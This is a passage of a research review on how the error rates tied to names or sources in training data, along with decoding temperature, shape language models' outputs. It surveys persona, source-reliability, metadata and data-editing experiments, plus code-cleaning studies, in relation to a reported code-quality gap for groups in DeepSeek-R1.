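Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Plain sampling picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the output keeps the rates found in the training text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

Greedy decoding always picks the likelier option, so at a single fork between a safe and an unsafe line it can hide a correlation completely. If the probability of the unsafe line rises from 20% to 25%, the model still writes the safe line every time. If it rises from 45% to 55%, the model goes from never writing the unsafe line to always writing it. Many systems fall between greedy decoding and plain sampling by dividing the log-odds by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 is plain sampling, and lower values favour the likelier option more strongly.

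| Decoding | Gap when 20% becomes 25% | Gap when 45% becomes 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 5 points | 10 points |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4.1 points | 19.8 points |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.3 points | 46.3 points |
| Greedy | 0 points | 100 points |

The effect is less dramatic over many tasks, because an odds ratio of 1.33 changes the greedy choice only on tasks where the risk without the name is already between 43% and 50%. The gap under greedy decoding therefore depends on how many of the tester's tasks fall in that range, which has little to do with the group.

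In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed the benign side of this in chess by training models on games between weak players. They prove that plain sampling, which reproduces the average of the players, can't beat the best of those players in their idealised setting. But at a temperature close to zero, two models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 respectively played at about 1500. Low temperature works like a majority vote, which discards blunders that only a minority of players would make in a given position.

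This should remove a lot of bad code too, as long as most programmers get each line right. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the sources' errors must be uncorrelated, but security mistakes are often correlated. If most tutorials paste the user's input straight into a database command, the majority vote selects the vulnerable code.

Training after pretraining can have a similar effect. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model with 70% confidence in an answer maximises its accuracy by giving that answer every time, not 70% of the time. Developers who reward correct answers therefore have no reason to preserve the original rates. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for instruction-following systematically broke calibration, and so did having the model reason step by step before answering. Both apply to DeepSeek-R1. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained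 Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also describes overconfidence as a common result of later training. The instruction-tuned models in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) were typically worse than simple baselines at matching probabilities implied by the text.

Such models can learn to match rates, though. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues substantially improved rate-matching in 12 models by fine-tuning them on examples drawn from known distributions, although this sometimes made their arithmetic worse. So d − b is a reasonable prediction for a freshly pretrained model at temperature 1, but a much less reliable one for a finished chatbot.

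### When a model exaggerates a correlation

Amplification means that a model's outputs show a stronger association than its training data did. Odds ratios are the best way to compare the two, because a gap in percentage points can grow merely because the tasks are harder. Amplification is also separate from harm. If a model writes buggy code 25% of the time for one group and 20% for everyone else, and its training data had the same rates, it amplifies nothing but still serves that group worse. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) makes the same point about criminal risk scores, which showed almost no amplification even though their errors affected groups unequally.

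The most obvious reason a model would exaggerate a correlation is that it always chooses the most likely option. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine indistinguishable photos of women in healthcare, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors. The most accurate classifier would label them all nurses. In a real dataset, 67% of the cooking pictures were labeled "female", and a model trained on it applied that label to 84%. But the same mechanism also makes uncommon outputs rarer. When Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on text that was toxic 23% of the time, its output was toxic only about 14.5% of the time. Bad code is usually in the minority too, so a model could produce fewer bugs overall while exaggerating the difference between groups on the few tasks where good and bad code are almost equally likely.

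The most systematic evidence comes from images. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) split pictures into two arbitrary classes and inverted the colours of some to create an artificial "group". They inverted 50% − ε of the pictures in one class and 50% + ε in the other, so ε set the strength of the correlation between group and class. The models amplified every correlation except zero, where there was nothing to amplify, and a perfect one, which could not get stronger. Amplification generally increased with the correlation until the correlation was nearly perfect.

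Hall and colleagues also found that amplification was high in the smallest models, fell as models grew, and then rose again, and that it was strongest early in training. They suspect that a small or partly trained model relies on whatever is easiest to detect, and inverted colours are much easier to detect than the object in the picture. In a variant where the group was harder to recognise than the class, the models weakened the correlation instead. A name in a prompt is much easier to detect than a subtle security flaw, which suggests that small code models might amplify a correlation between the two. However, Hall and colleagues counted only each model's top choice, so their results don't show whether the underlying probabilities were exaggerated as well.

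Amplification also depends on the amount of training data. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, showed that the usual training method can give too much weight to weakly predictive features when data are scarce. Hall and colleagues saw amplification increase as they shrank the training set, then decrease once it was very small, presumably because the models no longer learned the correlation. A name that appears in a few hundred files could be on either side of that peak.

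Top choices do match the training rates in one notable case. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled 30% of the cats in a set of training pictures as objects instead of animals, and trained a classifier until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. On new pictures it called roughly 30% of cats objects and left other animals largely unaffected. It had memorised individual pictures, so a new cat that resembled a mislabelled one also got the wrong label, whereas a classifier that had learned only the general rule would have called nearly all the cats animals. Language models rarely fit a large pretraining corpus that closely, but they may when a researcher fine-tunes them repeatedly on a small set of buggy files. The number of passes through the data could therefore change the curve even if the dose stays the same.

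### Reading the curve

Several of these mechanisms produce the same curve, so an experimenter can't identify the cause from the curve alone. Some can be ruled out with little extra work by testing the same trained model at temperature 1 and with greedy decoding, and by measuring the probability it assigns to known good and bad lines of code. If those probabilities change as the correlation grows but the generated code doesn't, the model has learned the association, but the decoding method keeps it from showing in the output.

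| Shape of the curve | Likely causes | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: the gap grows steadily from zero at the base rate | Calibrated imitation; a slope below 1 suggests competing clues or partial learning, and a slope above 1 suggests amplification | Slightly worse code near a name is enough for a slight gap, so uneven data could explain small gaps in finished models |
| Threshold: almost no gap up to some dose, then a steep rise | Greedy decoding, limited capacity, or a model that sorts sources into types | Modest differences in real data would do no harm in that model, but a larger model or different tasks could move the threshold |
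| Saturating: a steep rise at low doses, then a plateau | The model soon treats the name as a sign of an unreliable source, or good instructions and easy tasks cap the rate of bugs | A small imbalance could produce most of the gap, and the size of a gap would reveal little about how bad the data were |
| Flat: no gap at any dose | Too few documents, stronger clues elsewhere in the prompt, or no link between names and code quality | Evidence against the uneven-data explanation, provided that the same model does learn a link from a string found only in buggy files |

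## Small models trained from scratch on invented sources

Testing the curves predicted in the previous section requires a model whose training text comes from sources with known error rates, and the easiest way to get such text is to invent the sources. The experiments below test whether a model learns that one name goes with worse answers than another, and some of them vary the strength of that link. None of them involve group names or code.

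### Agents with a set error rate

The closest experiment is by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They wanted to explain how a model trained on unlabelled text can tell true statements from false ones. They start from the idea that text comes from many sources, which they call agents, and that agents who tend to be right share recognisable features. A model could group these agents into a truthful "persona" and then complete a new statement based on whether its source seems to belong to that group.

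They tested this in an artificial world of arithmetic. Every line of training text is an equation that begins with an agent's name:

agent | x op y = z

Here op is an invented operator with two possible readings, and the researchers chose one of them at random to count as true. A program picks an agent, an operator and two numbers, with equal chances for each option, and then sets

z = true reading of (x, y), with probability p,
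z = false reading of (x, y), with probability 1 − p.

The value of p depends on the agent and the operator. It is between 0.8 and 1 where the agent is truthful and between 0 and 0.2 where the agent is untruthful.

For one operator, the true reading gives the first two digits of x + x. The false reading adds the last digit of x + y to the first two digits of y. If x is 36 and y is 48, the true answer is 72 and the false answer is 4 + 48 = 52. An agent with p = 0.9 therefore writes 72 in nine cases out of ten and 52 in the rest. Joshi and colleagues made the two readings about equally complex so that the model would not favour the true one just because it was easier.

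The model was a small, four-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It was trained only on these equations, so it had no prior associations with the agents' names. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 512 equations each. If the model's imitation is calibrated, it should give 72 a probability of 0.9 after this agent's name.

In a harder test, Joshi and colleagues used seven agents, A to G, and four operators. A, B and C appeared in training with all four operators, but D to G appeared with only three. D was untruthful on all three, G was truthful on all three, and E and F were mixed. The researchers then looked at how the model completed equations in which D to G used the fourth operator.

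In one version, A and B were truthful on every operator and C on none, so the training text contained a truthful persona. The model's probability of giving a true answer rose with the agent's reliability, from D to G. It mostly gave true answers for G and false ones for D, fairly consistently over ten repetitions with different operator definitions, but results for E and F varied much more. Repeating the most common answer can't explain the false answers for D, because about 63% of the training equations with the fourth operator were true.

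In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap, so no agent was reliable in general. The results became erratic, and the model tended to give false answers even for G. According to Joshi and colleagues, this happened because the known agent most similar to G was untruthful on the fourth operator, and the model extended that agent's behaviour to G.

If group names work the same way, a quality gap could spread to tasks that never appeared next to the name. A model that had seen buggy database code near a group's name might also write worse web pages for that group. The result for G suggests that a name with a clean record could also get bad answers because its record resembles that of a worse source, so a control name is not independent of the other names in the training text.

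### Both answers are there

Joshi and colleagues also examined the model's internal state just before it answered. From that state, they trained simple classifiers to predict the first digit at which the true and false answers differ. One classifier predicted the true answer's digit correctly 92% to 100% of the time, and another predicted the false answer's digit correctly 79% to 96% of the time. Comparable classifiers for unrelated answers were correct only 24% to 48% of the time. The model apparently computed both answers whichever agent was named, and the agent's name affected which one it wrote.

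This could explain why a little fine-tuning can change a model's truthfulness so much. When the same researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an already trained language model, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions, its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning it on false answers instead lowered the rate to 10%. If the same is true of code, a model that writes an insecure program for one group may still be able to write the secure one.

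The differences in error rate were extreme, however. Truthful agents were wrong 10% of the time on average and untruthful ones 90%, an odds ratio of 81. Even error rates of 20% and 80% give an odds ratio of 16, compared with about 1.27 for the narrower estimate of DeepSeek-R1's Tibet gap. No agent had an error rate between 20% and 80% on any operator. E and F were intermediate only because they were mostly right on some operators and mostly wrong on others.

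The experiment might still offer some evidence about smaller differences in accuracy, because one truthful agent could be wrong 3% of the time and another 18%. Joshi and colleagues don't report whether the model distinguished such agents. The names were also far more frequent and prominent than a group's name in real code. In a related experiment from the study, each agent's name began at least 56,000 training equations. The researchers acknowledge that a real model usually has to work out the source from the text.

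### Errors without a name

Later work shows that a model can do this to some extent. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) removed the source names. Each training example contains two facts, such as a capital city and a person's nationality. Usually both are true, but in the remaining examples both have random answers instead. The only clue to the second fact's reliability is whether the first one is true.

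A small transformer memorised the true facts within about 1,000 batches, a batch being the set of examples used for one adjustment of the model. At that point it predicted a true second fact even when the first was false. It began to give the true second fact a lower probability in those cases only after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples, of which 1% (about 10,000) were false. If a researcher stopped training too early in an experiment on group names, the model could have memorised the right answers but show no gap.

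The model eventually learned the distinction even when only 0.1% of the examples were false. But the two facts in an example were always either both true or both corrupted, a far stronger link than in ordinary text. To see whether real text has any such link, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether events happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict (an odds ratio of roughly 2). This label covers events that the article itself reports as not having happened, so the figure does not measure how mistakes cluster in journalism.

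Llama 3-8B, an already trained model, was also sensitive to false context. It was about 4.5 times less likely to give the correct answer to a factual question after two false sentences than after two true ones. A few mistakes elsewhere in a prompt could therefore have a larger effect than the group name being tested.

### The missing middle doses

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested some of the error rates that Joshi and colleagues had not, again without source names. The training text gave each maths problem one correct solution and one, two or four wrong ones. Krestnikov measured how an 86-million-parameter model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones the error-making program could have produced.

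| Wrong solutions in the training text | Probability of a wrong solution, if the model matches frequencies | Probability the model gave to wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 43.7% |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 63.9% |

The share of probability on wrong solutions rose by 20 percentage points as the share of wrong solutions in the training text rose by 30. If a group's name had marked the worse text, this would be a dose-response curve with a slope of about two-thirds. Krestnikov concludes more cautiously that the preference for correct solutions does not shrink as errors become more common.

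The errors in that test were random, so the model could not predict which mistake a solution would contain. In other runs, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one consistent false rule. When correct and wrong solutions were equally common, the preference for correct ones disappeared at every model size. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one received between 46.7% and 49.3% of the probability. One false rule of a different design was an exception, with 55.6% on the correct solution in the largest model. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions in the training text, the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong solution in 72% of comparisons. When it produced 80%, the model did so in 90% of comparisons. Choosing the more likely solution each time, as greedy decoding would, therefore exaggerated the imbalance in the training text.

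This distinction probably matters for code. Loop errors differ from one program to the next, but pasting a user's input into a database command is the same mistake every time. If code behaves like these maths problems, a model should reproduce that kind of security flaw more faithfully than miscellaneous bugs. Krestnikov's largest models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, fit this pattern. They gave the correct solution a smaller share of the probability when a visible digit in the problem determined the mistake than when the mistake was random (43.4% against 54.9% at one size). But Krestnikov cautions that those models may simply have been less sure of the correct answer.

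In the study's main test, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions when Krestnikov counted every possible random error. Counting only the one error that appeared in training misleadingly raised the figure to 77.6%, because it left out the probability assigned to other errors. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the study after correcting this.

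Very small models can also make mistakes when their training text has no errors. On a related test with error-free training text, an 86-million-parameter model gave 99.7% of the probability to correct answers, but a 3.5-million-parameter model gave only 64.1%. A tester could easily blame the smaller model's mistakes on bad training examples that didn't exist. Each model therefore needs a comparison model of the same size trained on clean text.

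### Tags that mark reliable definitions

A source's track record might also affect how much a model later learns from it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this mainly by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters. In a smaller version of the experiment, they trained from scratch.

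The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. Some training documents were definitions, each consisting of a tag (a random six-character string), an alias and the person it stood for. The others were questions about an alias with their answers. For example, if xyz stood for Cleopatra, the answer to "what did xyz do?" was "Queen".

In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. A definition with the unreliable tag might identify abc as Socrates, while the answers said abc had lived in the UK. Each tag marked the definitions of about 1,000 people.

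The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with one tag and some with the other. It had no questions, so the model gained nothing in that stage by treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted the answers that exactly matched an accepted one. Over 20 runs with different random choices, the model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag.

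Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second. The difference between the two kinds of definition appeared only when the model had to use them to answer questions. It predicted the text of both equally well in training, so a check of that alone would have missed the effect.

The effect was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. In that direct test, definitions with a new tag worked better than those with the reliable one, which the researchers can't explain. When they merged the two stages, the reliable tag worked better. Comparing a good name with a bad one can't show which of them causes a difference, which is another reason to include a control name at the base rate.

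These questions contained the alias but not the tag. In another version, the researchers put the tagged definition right before the question, which is closer to naming a group in a prompt. The model used definitions with the reliable tag and learned to ignore those with the unreliable one.

### Weaker tags, smaller models

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted reliability by changing α, the share of reliable-tag definitions that were right and of unreliable-tag definitions that were wrong. At α = 0.5, the tags carry no information, and the model treated them alike. The difference in treatment grew with α. At 0.95, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag better than right ones with the unreliable tag, even though its training questions contradicted the wrong ones.

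The odds ratio between the two tags is [α/(1 − α)]², which is 361 at α = 0.95. The earlier example of 25% buggy files against 20% has an odds ratio of 1.33, which corresponds to an α of about 0.54. The researchers describe no result for α that close to 0.5. Their experiment shows that a name doesn't have to be a perfect signal, but it doesn't show that a realistic signal would be strong enough.

Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters. The researchers expected it to be stronger in larger models because the task depends on knowing facts about famous people. They also found it in GPT-Neo and Llama 2. They count T5, which has a different design, as another success, although the effect appeared on only one of two datasets in two-stage training. In single-stage training it seemed to appear on both, but accuracy was falling and they were unsure what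 was happening.

The effect does not require pretraining. It also appeared in a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch on aliases for the numbers 0 to 99, with questions about whether an alias's number was in a list. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. With more training questions about each alias, accuracy rose to 99% and the definitions stopped making a difference. Perhaps a group's name would also matter most on tasks for which the model has seen little other code.

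Larger batches weakened the effect, and it nearly disappeared when each training update used the whole dataset. The model also answered worse overall in that case, so batch size may not be the direct cause. In the direct test, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, which fits the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". By the same logic, a group's name at the top of a file might have a stronger effect than the same name in a comment after the code.

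The cause of the effect is unsettled. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured how new definitions and their questions would adjust the model after the first stage. The adjustments from a definition and its questions pointed in more similar directions if the definition had the reliable tag, so learning one would help more with the other. They don't know why the adjustments align. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers each source's reliability from its training data, much as Joshi and colleagues think models sort agents into personas.

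If a model first sees a group's name in bad examples, later good ones could be less effective. A developer who added well-written code mentioning a neglected group might then close less of the gap than expected. This is a guess about code, because the tag experiments used facts about people.

### Junk text and a label that offsets it

Bad training text can also crowd out good text even when it contains no mistakes for a model to imitate. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented biographies that gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch and calculated how many bits of these facts each model stored per parameter. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each biography 1,000 times, in varied wording, and about 1 bit after seeing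 it 100 times.

They then mixed in junk. One-eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies and seven-eighths from biographies of 100 million other people. The junk was not wrong. It was useless because each person in it appeared too rarely for the model to remember. With 200,000 people in the useful set, the ratio implies that each junk person appeared about 1.4 times. (Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2, apparently leaving out the factor of seven.)

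The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of up to 20. Allen-Zhu and Li recovered much of the loss by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the model what the token meant. The table compares the knowledge stored in each case with that of a model trained on the useful biographies 100 times and on no junk.

| Times the model saw each useful biography | With junk | With junk and a token on useful text |
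|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 300 | 33% | 100% |
| 600 | 67% | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 77% | Not reported |

Junk that kept repeating the biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. The damage seems to come from junk that keeps introducing new facts, on which training is wasted. The token lets the model separate the text worth remembering from the rest.

A group's name could conceivably have the opposite effect. If it occurred mostly in text with little to learn, such as machine-generated listings, the model might devote less capacity to other documents containing the name. It would then learn less about the group and make mistakes because it lacked information. As with rare names, this would affect answers to questions about the group more than the security of code.

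The correlation in the experiment was also much stronger than a realistic one, since the token appeared in every useful document and in no junk document. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test a token that was right only somewhat more often than chance. They also tested only the 1:7 mixture, and results at one ratio may not carry over to others, given the threshold that Gu and colleagues found, which also shifts with model size.

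### Real websites as sources

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters on real web pages, putting the website's address in front of each page. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the models would also work without them. They then tested how a 1.6-billion-parameter model answered questions preceded by the address of either 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, or Fact Monster, a trivia site.

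| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

CommonsenseQA scores differ by 7.3 points between the two addresses, mostly because Fact Monster's address raised the score. Compared with no address, 4chan's lowered it by 1.1 points. The largest effect of 4chan's address was a 2.9-point drop on ARC-Easy, about 1.4 standard errors if the test has 1,000 questions and the two sets of answers are independent. All four scores fell with 4chan's address, so it may well do some harm, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that Fact Monster's address helps. The researchers also trained only one model per setting.

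It's unclear how much of this is due to accuracy, because Fact Monster's pages, unlike 4chan's, look like quiz questions. The experiment also doesn't control the error rate, since each site's pages contain whatever mistakes their writers made.

Gao and colleagues found that meaningless codes could replace the addresses in training and still serve their main purpose, grouping pages from the same source. A model can therefore use a name that has no meaning of its own. But a made-up address, "factquizmaster", also raised the CommonsenseQA score by about 6 points. The model can't have seen examples from that site, so the improvement must have come from the words in the address or from sites with similar names. A real group's name could likewise affect answers through its associations alone, a problem that meaningless names avoid.

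Other studies suggest that broad labels are less useful to a model than specific ones. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses matched standard training while using 40% less text, but quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores did help if they were fine-grained. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used text generated from artificial grammars and found that such labels can worsen performance on some tasks. These studies measure how well a model learns overall, not whether it writes worse answers for particular names. But a group's name covers the work of many programmers, so it may be a weaker signal of code quality than the address of a single site.

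The comparison with ordinary training also suggests that the effect is small. Gao and colleagues gave a suitable address for each test to a model that had trained on the same web pages without addresses in front. Its average score over ten tests, which had right and wrong answers, rose from 55.7% to 55.8%, while the score of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. Wikipedia's address did make the text written by both models less toxic, so a source name can also affect a conventionally trained model.

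## Experiments that edit real training text

An experimenter can set the error rate of an invented source exactly, but a name in real text is only one of many cues a model can learn from. Some researchers have therefore edited real training text and retrained models on it. A few changed which words occur together, and others changed how much bad code the text contained. A test with group names has to make both kinds of change at once.

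### Changing pronouns late in training

An early experiment of this kind used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training text and its order. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) started from copies of four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved shortly before the end of training. They repeated training on the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the total, after changing the masculine pronouns to feminine ones and keeping everything else the same, including the order of the text. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also edited the last 21%.

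The main test was WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in different professions. The score was the share of questions on which the model gave the stereotyped pronoun a higher probability than the other one. It fell at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. Scores on a second test of gender bias also fell at every size, but they fluctuated so much during training that the researchers were unsure how reliable the test was. The models' general ability to predict text barely changed. The smallest retrained model is public as *pythia intervention 70m deduped*.

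The edit changed only 7% of the training text, and the models had already trained on the other 93% with its masculine pronouns intact. A model that reproduced the average of its training text would hardly have changed, so the reversal in the largest model suggests that late text has a disproportionate effect, at least for this kind of association. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, training order had little effect on which passages a model memorised word for word. If late text also has a disproportionate effect in code, buggy files that mention a group could produce a larger gap when they appear near the end of training, so an experimenter would need to spread them evenly.

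The edit also made "she" more common for everyone, instead of changing the link between one profession and one pronoun. If half the professions in the test are stereotypically male and half female, a model that always chose "she" would score 50% and appear unbiased. Part of the fall could therefore come from a general drift towards "she". But that drift alone could not push the score below 50%, so it doesn't fully explain the largest model's reversal.

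Models can also favour one pronoun when nothing in the sentence suggests a gender. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024), versions of Pythia had fairness scores of about 12% to 27% on such sentences, meaning they were seldom neutral between the two pronouns. A general tendency can also mislead a test of group names, because a model that writes more bugs for everyone can look biased against whichever group is tested. Comparing each name with a control name avoids this.

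### Editing only the relevant documents

Nadkarni and colleagues made their edits more selective. Their recipe requires the training text in its original order and saved copies of the model from which training can resume. They used two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion and with 7 billion parameters. For a fact such as "Picasa is a product of Google", the recipe works like this:

1. **Choose the test items.** The researchers tested a series of saved copies to find when the model first got each fact right and kept getting it right. The text that the model read just before that point might contain the cause.
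2. **Find the relevant documents.** They searched that stretch of text for documents that mention both Picasa and Google.
3. **Edit them.** They replaced each one with an unrelated document from the next stretch of training. In over 96% of cases the replacement had exactly the same number of tokens.
4. **Retrain and measure.** They went back to the copy from before that stretch, trained it on the edited text, and compared it with a copy that they had retrained on the original text.

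The stretches lasted only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. The researchers also tried the reverse edit, moving relevant documents forward from the next stretch to see if the model would learn the facts sooner. The table gives the results for facts, where "guessing" means always choosing the most common answer for that type of fact.

| Edit | Share of documents replaced | Result for the targeted facts |
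|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that mention both terms | 0.5% to 4.7% | Accuracy fell, but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above guessing |
| Remove documents that mention either term | 17.3% to 43.7% | The model did not learn the facts |
| Add documents that mention both terms | 1.3% to 9.9% | Accuracy rose, but not to 100% |

If joint mentions in that stretch were the only cause, removing them should have reduced accuracy to chance. It didn't, and Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model might have picked up part of the fact from earlier text, pieced it together from several documents, or learned it through related terms. Removing every document that mentioned either term did stop the learning, but that edit changed up to 53.4% of the text.

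The same could happen with a group's name. A model might connect Tibet with buggy code partly through files that mention Lhasa but never Tibet. An experimenter who fixed only the files containing "Tibet" would then remove only part of the gap, and might wrongly conclude that the rest did not come from the training data. Invented names make this less likely, because they have no related terms except those the experimenter gives them.

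The edits barely changed accuracy on all the other facts. The researchers also tried replacing the relevant documents with ones about the same type of fact but a different pair, such as another product and its maker. This lowered accuracy about as much as using unrelated documents, so accuracy depended on documents about the specific pair. These results are encouraging for a test with several names, although Joshi and colleagues found that one agent's record could affect a similar agent's answers.

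### Imprecise searches and noisy runs

Many exam questions have no pair of names to search for, so for three sets of multiple-choice questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used a keyword search that ranks documents by how well they match a question and its answer. Replacing 15.4% of the documents cut the smaller model's accuracy on targeted science questions from 89.8% to 48.3%. The drop was smaller on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, where replacing 10.2% of the documents cut the same model's accuracy from 89.8% to 76.0%.

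The search was often imprecise. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each document in a sample of the matches contained enough information to answer its question. Between 9.8% and 61.3% did, depending on the questions and the search method. A study of bad code has a similar problem if an automatic checker chooses the bad examples, because each correct file that the checker labels as buggy leaves the study with fewer bad examples than the experimenter reports.

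Results varied a surprising amount even between training runs on unedited text. Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions that the model had answered correctly in one run. When they repeated the same training on the same text, the model averaged only 78.0% to 89.8% on those questions. On questions it had got wrong in the original run, the repeats averaged 11.9% to 21.3%. The researchers attribute this variation to the way training divides the work among many processors. Anyone who compared a single edited run with the original would mistake some of this noise for an effect of the edit, so the researchers repeated both the edited and the unedited runs.

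### Pronouns near professions

In their study of gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped pronouns only in documents that mention particular professions. This comes closer than the Pythia experiment to testing group names, because it leaves other documents unchanged.

| Model | Bias to reduce | Test items | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Towards men | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
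| 1 billion parameters | Towards women | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | Towards men | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | Towards women | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

They conclude that the documents they identified do not fully explain the models' biases. As with facts, changing the co-occurrence did not explain all of the behaviour. The larger model's results also rest on only 18 test items, so one changed answer moves the score by 5.6 points, more than the smaller of the two estimates of DeepSeek-R1's Tibet gap.

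The method would suit code well because it keeps each document's topic and style and changes only the few words that carry the association. For example, an experimenter could keep a real file that mentions a group and change only the line that looks up a customer. But neither pronoun experiment varied the strength of the association in small steps, so neither provides a dose-response curve.

### Removing low-quality code

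The other half of the test is whether bad code in training makes a model write bad code. *Quality In, Quality Out* examined this with DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-1.3B, a small code model from the company behind DeepSeek-R1. The researchers collected 4,413,130 Python functions from public projects, each with a description in English. They then ran Semgrep, which searches code for known bad patterns, with 686 rules. It flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98%, for problems that ranged from useless code to serious security holes. Another 0.84% contained syntax errors.

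They fine-tuned one copy of the model on all the functions and another on only those without a flag or a syntax error. Both copies and the original model then wrote the same 551,641 functions from their descriptions.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality functions in the fine-tuning data | None used | 4.98% | 0% |
| Low-quality functions in the output | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
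| Functions with syntax errors in the output | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Security problems in the output (calculated) | About 5,150 | About 5,030 | About 2,760 |
| Problems solved on a separate coding test | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data reduced the share of low-quality functions by almost two-thirds and did not significantly change how often the model solved problems on the separate test. In one example, the model trained on all the data used MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data, while the one trained on the cleaned data used the stronger SHA-256.

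The reported odds ratio of 6.37 is easy to misread. It comes from the prompts on which only one of the two models wrote a low-quality function. For every such prompt where the fault was the cleaned model's, there were 6.37 where it was the other's. The odds ratio used elsewhere here comes from the overall rates and is much smaller:

(0.0585 / 0.9415) / (0.0216 / 0.9784) ≈ 2.8.

These figures imply that only the model trained on the full data wrote a low-quality function on about 24,100 prompts, only the model trained on the cleaned data did on about 3,800, and both did on about 8,100. Cleaning the data therefore fixed roughly three-quarters of the low-quality functions but introduced some new ones.

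### How closely the output matched the data

Many of the model's low-quality functions were probably its own errors and not imitations of the training data. Low-quality functions made up similar shares of the training data (4.98%) and the output (5.85%), but the kinds of problem were quite different. Breaches of good practice, such as not setting a time limit on a web request, made up about 53% of the problems in the data and 25% of those in the output. Maintainability problems went from about 20% to 65%. The model often left out the parentheses needed to call a function, or wrote an "if" statement that did the same thing either way, and these mistakes were rare in the human code.

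The model fine-tuned on cleaned data still wrote some low-quality functions, although Semgrep had found none in that data. Some of these may come from pretraining on two trillion tokens, whose quality the researchers couldn't examine. Comparing the two fine-tuned models removes much of this background. A difference of 4.98 points in the data produced a difference of 3.69 points in the output, a slope of about 0.74. Krestnikov's slope for maths errors was about two-thirds, but this experiment had only two doses, too few to show the shape of a curve.

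The published percentages imply that cleaning cut security problems by about 45%, compared with 69% for problems of all kinds. The 45% figure is more relevant to CrowdStrike's finding, which concerns security.

The researchers used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the output. They checked 400 of its reports by hand and found 97.75% correct, so false alarms are not a serious concern. But that check can't reveal flaws that Semgrep misses. A flaw that matched none of the 686 rules stayed in the cleaned data and would not count against either model. The study also appears to have only one training run of each kind. The very large number of prompts removes most of the chance variation between answers, but not the variation between training runs.

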